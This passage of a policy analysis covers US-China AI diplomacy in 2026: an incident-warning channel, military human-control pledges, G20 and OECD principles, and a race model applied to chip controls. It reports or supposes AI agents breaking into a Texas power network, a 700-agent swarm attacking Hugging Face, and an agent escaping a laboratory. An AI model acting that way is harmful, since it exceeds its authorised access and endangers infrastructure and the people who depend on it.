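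Some reports attached the phrase "minimum guardrails" to the Shenzhen summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes it to an interview that Trump gave NBC, in which he also said that the leaders "didn't get into the definition". The article converts its dollar figures into yen, so the quotation may have been translated into Japanese and back. At the White House the next day, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Chinese account in Global Times (2026) does not mention guardrails. The safest reading is that Trump announced an intention to agree on something. In Shenzhen that same week, he also said that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

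Bessent announced the military understanding on American television on 20 November. He said humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These rules differ, since an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a person breaks the first but perhaps not the second. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's wording is compatible with what Bessent described, but it does not mention weapons.

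Even a written agreement could miss part of the danger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever it recommends. A human would still be involved, but might have only seconds to disagree.

### How a warning would work

Neither government has published rules for the incident channel, but Karson and Koh's design shows what they would have to decide. Suppose a Chinese company tells an AI agent to find cheap computing power, and the agent breaks into the network of an electricity company in Texas.

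The first thing to settle is which events would count as triggers. Karson and Koh would cover sudden events in which an AI system malfunctions, falls into the wrong hands or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property on a scale that needs an urgent response. They would exclude slow deterioration and attacks that clearly come from a state. The Texas break-in would qualify, though the Americans could not know at first that it was an accident. The most valuable thing China could tell them is that nobody ordered it, but they would have reason to doubt this, because China would say the same if somebody had.

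The sender would be a government agency, which would first have to hear from the company. For the United States, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already has testing agreements with major American developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. They want civilian hosts because worsening relations disrupt military channels most.

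The message would contain technical facts: which system is involved, which networks it has entered, what seems to stop it, and whom to call. Karson and Koh would leave accusations and intelligence out of it. They recommend a shared template, which the two sides could base on existing work such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents.

Neither government has announced a reporting deadline. The World Health Organization's rules give a country 24 hours after assessing an event to report a potential international health emergency. That would be slow for incidents involving AI agents, which can do a great deal of damage in a day. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July had 700 agents. A short first notice within an hour or so, followed by corrections, would be more useful than a full report the next day, provided both sides accept that first notices will often be wrong.

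The hardest problem is that governments have an incentive to stay silent about incidents. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion until Swedish engineers detected the fallout two days later. Let *q* be the chance that the other government traces an incident anyway, *S* the harm if that government then suspects a deliberate attack, and *C* the harm from admitting the incident, including embarrassment, demands for compensation and the exposure of a weakness. A government that considers only these will report when *q* × *S* is greater than *C*. If *S* is 100 and *C* is 20, it will report only when it thinks the chance of discovery is above one in five.

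American investigators would have a good chance of tracing an agent that shut down a Texas power station, but they would probably never hear of one that engineers in Hangzhou caught within hours of its escape from a laboratory. The channel will work best for incidents that the other side can already see, and will leave out most of the near misses that both could learn from. A government that expects useful warnings in return has an extra reason to report them, and regular reviews would give officials a place to ask awkward questions. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes such reviews as part of a standing dialogue modelled on the two militaries' regular talks on maritime safety.

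A military hotline connects people who can order forces to hold back, and the caller usually knows where his own ships and aircraft are. In an AI incident, however, the government making contact may not know what its own company's system is doing, and the recipient needs an engineer more than a general. Speed also matters, and the existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

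Hotlines have also failed because nobody answered. Karson and Koh recall that calls to Beijing went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. A written notice avoids part of this problem, because it arrives whether or not anyone picks up. The State Department already has experience with such a system, a centre that the United States set up to exchange nuclear notifications with Moscow. But a written notice cannot make anyone stand down, so the two countries would still need their planned agreement on military crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they promised to sign it in September.

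### Trust, checking and leverage

Some analysts expect little from the talks until the two governments trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replied, in Lim and Kok's report, that a warning system does not need strategic trust because it starts from shared vulnerabilities. He is right about warnings, since the Texas company can check a Chinese message against its own network. His argument doesn't apply to the military understanding, because neither side can inspect the other's command systems.

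Verification matters less if the two sides promise each other nothing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes "parallel" action, in which each government tests and restrains AI for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. Parallel action barely changes the race itself, however. In the racing calculation, shared test results can persuade a government that *p*, the safety gain from testing, is larger than it thought, but they don't reduce *D*, the harm from losing ground. Only a mutual commitment of the kind McGuire wants would do that, and it would need verification. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects the notification system to change little about the competition.

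Harjani also notes that the arrangement leaves out private companies, which would usually know about an incident first. Each government can fix this only through its own domestic rules. A Chinese rule requiring Alibaba to report an escaped agent within an hour would do more for American safety than another summit, and an equivalent American rule would do more for Chinese safety. Karson and Koh admit that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would open the channel anyway, because domestic systems could take too long to mature.

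The talks leave out chip controls, the subject China cares about most. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York. McGuire and the Brookings paper both favor keeping chip controls separate from safety talks, so that supporters of tough controls can also support the talks. Events in November gave limited evidence that this can work. The United States tightened the rules on remote access to chips on 16 November, China objected, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety three days later. But Beijing has placed the dialogue inside its trade consultations, where Chinese negotiators can raise chips at any time.

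China has used communication channels as leverage before. It cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. It might also demand concessions for joining or staying in an AI channel. Karson and Koh think the best protection is that both sides fear AI incidents about equally, since a government that wants the warnings will not cut them off to gain leverage. This reasoning seems to hold for technicians, but it is less certain to hold for leaders in a crisis over Taiwan, when a warning would matter most.

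Washington could misuse the talks as well. The fourth item, keeping dangerous capabilities from criminals, conflicts with China's practice of releasing open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on this point as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry, and they suggest joint work on making open models safer. Nobody yet knows how to secure a model that users can freely modify, so the two sides are less likely to agree soon on this item than on any other.

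Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation offers sceptics a sensible test in *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026). Harding would judge a summit by whether China has made measurable progress on its earlier commitments. Outsiders cannot measure progress on the nuclear understanding, but they could on the incident channel if the two governments announced when the channel opened and how often they had tested it.

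### Countries outside the room

Other governments have reason to worry about a US–China deal. In May, Bessent said that the United States would write its own best practices and values into the planned rules and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal. Other countries could fairly conclude that they would receive the rules without having discussed them. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the opening speaker told delegates that "no country can navigate this alone", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

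In September, a reporter asked whether China's dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for global AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should remain the main channel and described the bilateral talks as one path among others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position lets Beijing negotiate as one of two great powers while speaking for the majority at the UN.

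The strength of the objection depends on the item. A promise by two governments to warn each other, or to keep humans in charge of their own nuclear weapons, takes nothing from Kenya or Brazil. Testing is different because American and Chinese companies sell their models everywhere, so a test that both governments accept would become the world's test by default. That test might cover cyberattacks in English and Chinese but not medical questions in Swahili.

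Third countries could also suffer an incident without hearing about it. If an American AI agent damaged a bank in Zambia, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not alert the Zambian government. Karson and Koh would let more participants join their channel later. Until then, the two governments could promise to pass on any warning that concerns another country. This would take little effort and give the rest of the world a reason to want the channel to work.

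## What China has endorsed at the G20, and where the OECD comes in

The incident channel involves only the United States and China, but both have also supported common texts on AI at the G20 alongside the other large economies, most recently in September 2026. These texts suggest that the division into blocs has limits only if supporting one commits a government to something. A government endorses a text by supporting it politically, adheres to it by formally joining the instrument, and implements it by changing its own practice to fit. China has endorsed the G20's principles on AI but has not adhered to the OECD recommendation from which ministers took them.

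### Did China endorse the OECD principles?

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for trustworthy AI, addressed to everyone who builds or uses it, and five recommendations for governments. Eighteen days after the OECD adopted it, G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, issued the G20 AI Principles, which contain the same ten items in almost the same words. As a G20 member, China endorsed the G20 principles, not the OECD Recommendation. Informa Connect's legal commentary *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described the ministers as endorsing the OECD principles, which could wrongly suggest that China did so too.

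The ministers endorsed a statement of their own, G20 (2019), in which they committed themselves to a human-centred approach "guided by the G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI" and added that the principles are non-binding. In the first sentence of the annex containing the principles, G20 (2019), the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments. Diplomats take note of a text to record that it exists without approving it, so the G20 did not support the half that asks governments to act. The United States had already accepted both halves at the OECD, where China had accepted neither.

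Surprisingly, one of the five principles China endorsed asks AI developers and users to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". Chinese leaders describe their own political system as a democracy, so they could accept the phrase without conceding anything. The G20 annex also omits the OECD's definitions and its instruction to monitor what governments do, both of which would have made such phrases harder to interpret loosely.

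China isn't on the OECD's list of adherents either. Agence Europe reported that 42 countries, including the United States "but not China", signed the recommendation when the OECD adopted it in 2019. A later report to the organisation's ministers, OECD (2024), lists 46 adherents as of December 2023: the 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which counts ten adherents from outside the OECD. Besides Saudi Arabia and the eight listed in 2023, the tenth is probably the European Union, which takes part in the OECD's work without being a member. Ten non-members would bring the total to 48, but the OECD website gives 47, so one of the counts is probably out of date. Neither the OECD nor Beijing has announced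 that China has joined.

China could ask to adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation, which is open to all non-adherents. Egypt and Saudi Arabia have adhered, so a country need not be a democracy. The OECD describes adherence as a political commitment and expects adherents to do their best to implement the text. An OECD committee must report on implementation by May 2029, five years after the latest revision. New members of the Global Partnership on AI must show their commitment by adhering to the recommendation, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*. Existing members must then agree by consensus, so the United States could keep China out of the partnership.

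It is harder to tell how much adherence changes what governments do. The OECD found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy by early 2024, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. But China published a national AI plan in 2017, two years before the recommendation existed, so governments evidently write such strategies without the OECD's help. The wording of laws provides better evidence. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI are both binding, and both use the definition of an AI system from the OECD's non-binding recommendation.

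### Safety, accountability and regulation compared

A hospital might use an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, and the system might wrongly put a man with a heart attack near the bottom.

On safety, the 2019 G20 principles call for AI systems to work properly throughout their lives, including under foreseeable misuse, and not to pose "unreasonable safety risk". Under these principles, the hospital and its supplier should be able to trace the data and decisions behind the ranking, and should manage risks systematically. The OECD's original recommendation contained the same clauses, but its members revised it in 2024 to call for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The revision also asks for human oversight that addresses deliberate misuse. Under the revised text, hospital staff should be able to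 overrule the ranking or switch the system off. The G20 principles have not changed since ministers agreed them in 2019, so the version China has endorsed lacks the override clause.

The Carolina Principles do not contain the word "safety". They do not mention "AI" either, because the G20 wrote them for emerging technologies in general. The accompanying ministerial statement uses "safety" once, in a passage about using AI to compare test data between trading partners. Ministers preferred "secure", "reliable" and "trustworthy". Security usually means protection against attackers, and a secure triage system may still misjudge a heart attack. "Trustworthy" could cover that failure, but ministers did not define it.

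The provisions on accountability have shrunk even more. Under the 2019 G20 text, the people and organisations that develop or operate an AI system are accountable for its proper functioning. The OECD's 2024 revision moved traceability and risk management into this principle and added a duty to work with suppliers and users on risks. The Carolina Principles mention accountability only for government research grants, and the G20 statement mentions it only as a condition for public bodies adopting AI. A public hospital might therefore be accountable for how it uses an AI system, but neither text makes the company that built the system accountable.

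The 2026 texts are much more detailed about regulation, but the recommendations that the G20 noted in 2019 already called for governments to adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition. In the Carolina Principles, ministers aim to apply existing sector rules where appropriate, limit new rules to problems that existing law cannot adequately address, and allow exemptions in supervised trials known as regulatory sandboxes. They also aim to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". For example, a medical regulator that spends a year checking the triage system would reasonably count the patients whom the system could have helped during that year. The principles have no matching clause on the harm of approving a system too early, though regulators may consider "other factors".

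News reports made these commitments sound stricter than they are. Eastland's Bloomberg article, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, says that the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published texts contain no such clause. Before the meeting, a White House official said that the United States would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Either American negotiators dropped the demand or others refused it. Rozen and Whittington wrote for Reuters that the signatories agreed to avoid entirely new regulations for AI, which is also firmer than the clause on limiting new rules to gaps.

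According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), Kratsios argued that the principles fit any legal system. He was probably right, which is also why the principles cannot require much. The European Union can keep its AI Act and China can keep assessing the security of models before release, because each can describe its rules as a response to new problems that older laws did not cover.

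### "Acknowledge", "aim to" and "preserve national sovereignty"

G20 members now use weaker language about their own AI principles. According to Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, leaders promised to advance the implementation of the principles in Rome in 2021 and reaffirmed their commitment to them in New Delhi in 2023. At Chapel Hill, ministers wrote only that they "acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI", including the principles. This wording recognises that the principles exist and matter, and it does not cancel the earlier support, but ministers who wanted to renew the promise would have used "reaffirm". The Chapel Hill statement does not mention the OECD.

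The Carolina Principles introduce each of their three lists of measures with "We aim to", so a government can keep its commitment without carrying out the measures, as long as it tries or intends to. In the G20 statement, ministers say "We aim to build our own sovereign policy frameworks informed by The Carolina Principles". Each government builds its own framework, so there is no common rule, and a government can set aside most of the principles and still say its framework is "informed by" them.

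Ministers also called on members to preserve national sovereignty in governing these technologies. Any member accused of ignoring the principles can cite this language in its defence. It suits both the United States and China, since neither wants outside control of its AI. The 2019 G20 text paired human rights with democratic values. The 2026 texts mention neither and refer instead to "fundamental freedoms".

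The statement also uses some firmer verbs. Ministers "will pursue practical measures" to buy AI and use it in public services, and "will ensure" that people develop the skills employers want. A third text from the meeting, the AI Prosperity Objectives in G20 (2026), adds training schemes that companies and universities support voluntarily. All of these measures concern spreading AI, which every member already wants to do.

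China, Russia and the United States all backed the texts, but it is less certain that every G20 member did. The texts come from the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", whereas Lutnick spoke of "all 20 countries", according to IANS. But only 19 of the G20's members are countries, and the United States had announced in December 2025 that it would not invite South Africa during its presidency. ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial brings global leaders to NC; here's what to know* (2026) reported that leaders from 19 countries were expected, a number that could include guests.

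### What ministers left out about frontier models

None of the three Chapel Hill texts mentions frontier models, loss of human control, AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological weapons, though some people at the meeting had such risks in mind. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, asked the officials by video to set up safety tests for AI systems, Rozen and Whittington reported. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology, told Bloomberg that the recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely, but that agreement among so many countries was not easy. In the same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability, according to Stan.

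Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. He advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, and wanted companies to take responsibility for the safety of their products. This is good advice for a technology whose failures are small and visible, because regulators can learn from each one, but poor advice for a system whose first serious failure could be very large. The danger had also become less hypothetical after agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

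The Carolina Principles do not encourage governments to test frontier models, but a government can do so without contradicting them. It could argue that a model able to find unknown software vulnerabilities raises the kind of novel problem for which ministers allow new rules.

### What China's delegate said

China sent its science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, and a vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, who spoke in the sessions on trade. According to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a Chinese business news report, Jiang wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting the relevant standards, within a global system that is open, fair and non-discriminatory. He called open source part of the nature of AI and an effective way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. He also wanted governments to protect intellectual property while promoting the sharing of research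 results and technical experience.

Some of this overlaps with the statement ministers signed, which supports standards that foster "open, fair, non-discriminatory" competition. But the statement does not mention the UN, and the Carolina Principles favour standards that are "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led". An industry-led process gives companies more power than they have in the UN's own standards body, the International Telecommunication Union, which is an organisation of states. Jiang also seems to have gone beyond China's 2025 action plan, which left technical standards largely to ISO and IEC.

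So China supported a text that omitted its main institutional demand. Yicai's report mentions no formal reservation. Beijing was willing to object when it cared enough, as it did at the finance ministers' meeting that week. It evidently considered the missing reference to the UN an acceptable concession, or thought it didn't matter in a non-binding text.

### Who signed what

The G20 texts are part of a longer series. Since 2019, the United States and China have repeatedly faced the same choice in different bodies and under different American presidents.

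| Date | Text or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Supported | Supported |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on building AI capacity | Joined the consensus | Proposed it |
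| February 2025 | Paris summit statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declined to sign | Signed |
| August 2025 | UN resolution setting terms for the scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Did not force a vote | Joined the consensus |
| February 2026 | UN vote appointing the scientific panel | Voted against | Voted in favour |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |
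| July 2026 | First session of the Global Dialogue | Took part at working level | Took part and promoted its open models |
| September 2026 | Carolina Principles and Chapel Hill statement | Proposed and endorsed | Endorsed |

The Bletchley Declaration, from the first global summit on AI safety, came closest to covering the matters that ministers left out at Chapel Hill. It recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, deliberately or by accident. China was among the 28 countries that signed it, along with the European Union. Six months later in Seoul, China did not sign the ministers' text on safety, but the Chinese company Zhipu joined Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others in separate company pledges, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Such pledges can affect safety more directly than ministerial ones because the companies run the tests.

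The UN bodies give each power less control than a G20 meeting does. The forty experts on the scientific panel serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI each year, to inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments and others discuss AI at the annual Global Dialogue. Although neither body can make rules, the United States opposed the panel's appointment as an overreach of the UN's mandate. It lost the vote 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. It objected to the institution itself, since a panel that summarises research would not have limited any American company.

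American conduct also depends on who is president. The first Trump administration supported the 2019 texts, and the Biden administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul. The second Trump administration declined to sign in Paris and opposed the UN panel, but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration and wrote the Carolina Principles. A political endorsement does little to bind the next president. China's record is steadier, partly because Xi has been in power throughout, and Seoul is the only entry in which China withheld its support.

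Measuring whether governments keep their promises is not enough to establish what endorsements achieve. Raina and Batra's team at the University of Toronto assessed compliance with a pledge from the 2023 New Delhi G20 summit, in which leaders promised to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussion of its governance. All twenty members assessed, including the United States, China and Russia, scored 100 per cent. The scores are little evidence of restraint, because members could earn credit by affirming the goal verbally, and the promise of further discussion only required them to hold discussions. Argentina's credits included a seminar on web accessibility and AI. Most of the Carolina Principles could not be assessed this way, because nobody can observe whether a government has "aimed" to do something.

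### Why each power wants the other's name

The United States asks China to sign texts on AI while trying to stop it from getting advanced chips. On the day of the endorsement, Lutnick described the G20 as a collaborative forum and indicated that he saw no reason to ease the export restrictions, Eastland reported. The G20 texts have no clause on chips, so the restrictions do not breach them, and signing them gave China no claim to the chips.

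That signature helps Washington mainly in other countries. American companies want to sell the same products everywhere, and strict rules in Brazil or Indonesia would make this slower and more expensive. If even China supports light regulation, a government that wants tighter rules looks more isolated. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Reuters that China's progress had made the administration more anxious to keep the rest of the world "within the American tech ecosystem". But light rules also help Chinese exporters, who compete for the same customers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta urged the meeting not to restrict open-weight models, and Alibaba and DeepSeek would benefit from that at least as much as Meta. Countries that mainly import AI have more reason to want checks. Canada, for example, had signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing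 innovation with public trust and safety.

The Chapel Hill statement also contains phrases that each side can use against the other. Ministers seek to address "technology transfer requirements not on a voluntary basis" and unnecessary rules that force companies to store data locally, two long-standing American complaints about China. They also recognise the importance of remedies for stolen trade secrets, which American officials could cite when they accuse Chinese firms of distilling their models. China can quote the passage encouraging members to promote access to secure and trustworthy models. That same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models.

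China's larger gain is to its reputation. By supporting a text that Washington wrote, at a meeting Washington hosted, Beijing can present itself as accepting common rules even when others exclude it from supply-chain agreements such as Pax Silica. American refusals in Paris and at the UN make this easier. Signing did not slow China's work on its own organisation either, since it ratified the WAICO agreement two months later. The disadvantage for China is that Washington can also use the endorsement. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Lutnick calling the result "a historic moment of unity", and Washington can now cite China in support of light regulation if a WAICO member proposes something stricter.

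Some scholars see more in the G20 than this exchange of advantages. Turobov (2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. He concludes that the G20 has quietly built cooperation and kept AI apart from great-power competition. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), which covers 327 documents from the G20 and three regional bodies, also rejects the picture of a zero-sum race. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every G20 member must accept the wording. China would reject any sentence describing it as a rival, however intense the rivalry was. The documents show that members can agree on a good deal once they leave the rivalry out, but they cannot show that the rivalry has little effect on what governments do afterwards.

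### Acceptance, cheap signal or choice of forum

China's endorsements, like American ones, can be read in three ways. A government may accept the content and intend to act on it. It may want to look cooperative by supporting words that commit it to nothing. Or it may care mostly about the forum, and support a text in a body where it has influence while refusing similar words elsewhere.

Endorsing the Carolina Principles is weak evidence that a government accepts them, because an insincere government would be almost as likely to sign as a sincere one. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a government means to follow a text. If a sincere government would certainly sign and an insincere one would sign 95 times out of 100, a signature raises the observer's estimate from 50 to about 51 per cent. If the text also required annual reports to outside reviewers, and only 20 in 100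 insincere governments would accept this, a signature would raise the estimate to about 83 per cent.

A government would show acceptance by making a concession. China could narrow its data storage rules and cite the G20 text as the reason, or add the OECD's override clause to its own regulations. The United States could drop an obstacle to trade in AI models that it would otherwise have kept. Carrying out existing plans would not count, which rules out most of the training and procurement in the Chapel Hill statement.

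The OECD and G20 texts of 2019 are nearly identical in wording, so comparing China's response to each comes close to a natural test of the forum reading. China supported the principles at the G20, where it can block what it dislikes, but has not joined the original at the OECD, where it has no vote. That fits a choice of forum, as does Jiang's plea for the UN. But it also fits a show of support that commits China to little, since the OECD version brings monitoring and the G20 version does not.

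China's actions in WAICO could show which explanation is more likely. If China proposed that WAICO members adopt a clause like the OECD's on overriding dangerous systems and report publicly on how they apply it, the OECD's membership would be the likely reason for China's absence from that list. If China avoided reporting in WAICO too, the reporting would be the more likely reason. The equivalent step for the United States, which chairs the G20 this year, would be to accept there the kind of shared scientific assessment it voted against at the UN.

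For now, the Carolina Principles fit best with the view that endorsement is a signal that commits governments to little, because no government had to change anything in order to sign. The view that governments respond mainly to the forum explains more of the wider record, such as the American vote against a harmless panel. The view that governments accept the content has the least support, though it shouldn't be ruled out for the 2019 principles. Legislators may still copy from them, as European legislators copied the OECD's definition.

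The next evidence will come from the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, where leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend, according to the Russian newspaper report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (Argumenty i Fakty, 2026). In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported that Washington had hollowed out the G20 agenda. Adoption would give the principles higher political standing but add no duties.

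A sentence about frontier models in the G20 text would be more informative. Trump and Xi have already agreed to build a channel for AI incidents, so neither can claim that the subject is too hypothetical for leaders. If they discuss it again in private and the G20 text omits it, both most likely prefer to settle it without the other members.

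## Does excluding China make advanced AI safer?

The United States will probably go on restricting China's access to advanced chips, whatever Trump and Xi discuss in Miami. Supporters of the restrictions argue that a secure American lead makes AI safer, because companies that are well ahead can spend time on testing. Critics reply that shutting China out makes the race fiercer, so both sides will take more risks. Both claims follow from a short mathematical model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

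### The race model

Armstrong and colleagues imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

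A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows how capable each team is, and that the leader is ahead of its closest rival by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If the rival holds back instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the rival. The rival will therefore undercut the leader when

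*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

This simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1. If the leader takes more care, the rival gains by rushing past it.

| Situation | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Highest safety level the leader can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Exclusion widens the gap and raises enmity | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
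| Exclusion raises enmity but the gap stays the same | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Relations improve and the gap stays the same | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but the dispute is over whether exclusion increases the gap by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. If it does, the leader is safer. In the table, enmity rises by a quarter, from 0.8 to 1.0, so the gap has to grow from 0.2 to more than 0.25 for exclusion to make the leader safer. The enmity in the inequality is the rival's, so it depends on how bad China thinks an American success would be.

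In the model, the leader spends its whole lead on safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, but real companies also want customers, and governments want military advantage. The model also assumes that the race ends with one winner and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, a careless company that finishes seven months later could still cause one. Armstrong and colleagues also treat the gap and enmity as fixed and separate, but a chip ban can change both at once.

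Another difficulty is that the gap in the model is between the top two teams, which are currently both American companies. A lead over China does not relieve the pressure Anthropic feels from OpenAI. More competitors also make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is two-thirds with two teams and three-quarters with three. If American companies agreed on common limits, they would behave more like a single team, and the gap with China would then be the one that mattered. The safety case for excluding China therefore depends on coordination between companies, which Amodei wants and the US government has not supported.

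With two teams and the same assumptions, the chance of disaster in the model is one-half if nobody knows how capable any team is and two-thirds if everybody does, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes more risks. This counts against governments sharing test results, but Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

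The most useful measure of how far Chinese models trail American ones is an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre for frontier models, found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

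Other figures make the race look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The October figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark with Anthropic's best score of 83.4.

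Figures for the gap in test scores and the gap in time can both be right, because scores bunch together near the top of a test, where a couple of points may represent months of work. Time is the better measure for this question because a company that delays a model by two months gives up two months of its lead, whatever happens to the scores.

The gap seems to have widened since October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, which may explain part of the difference. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts one recent Chinese model, GLM 5.3, six to seven months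 behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months.

To convert a lead in months into the model's Δ, a developer would need to know how much time it could save by dropping every precaution, because the model uses the same units for capability and safety. If it could save ten months, a seven-month lead would be a Δ of 0.7, and the leader could take a good deal of care even against a rival with maximum enmity. If it could save three years, the same lead would be a Δ of about 0.2. Developers do not publish this figure, and it probably changes as AI takes over more of the research.

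### What the chip controls cover

Even before November 2026, the United States required licences to sell its most advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. Many of those companies rented the chips instead. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, largely because data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule from October 2023 covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention renting.

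On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, released a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, which took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covers access through intermediaries and can apply to chips that a data centre already owns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

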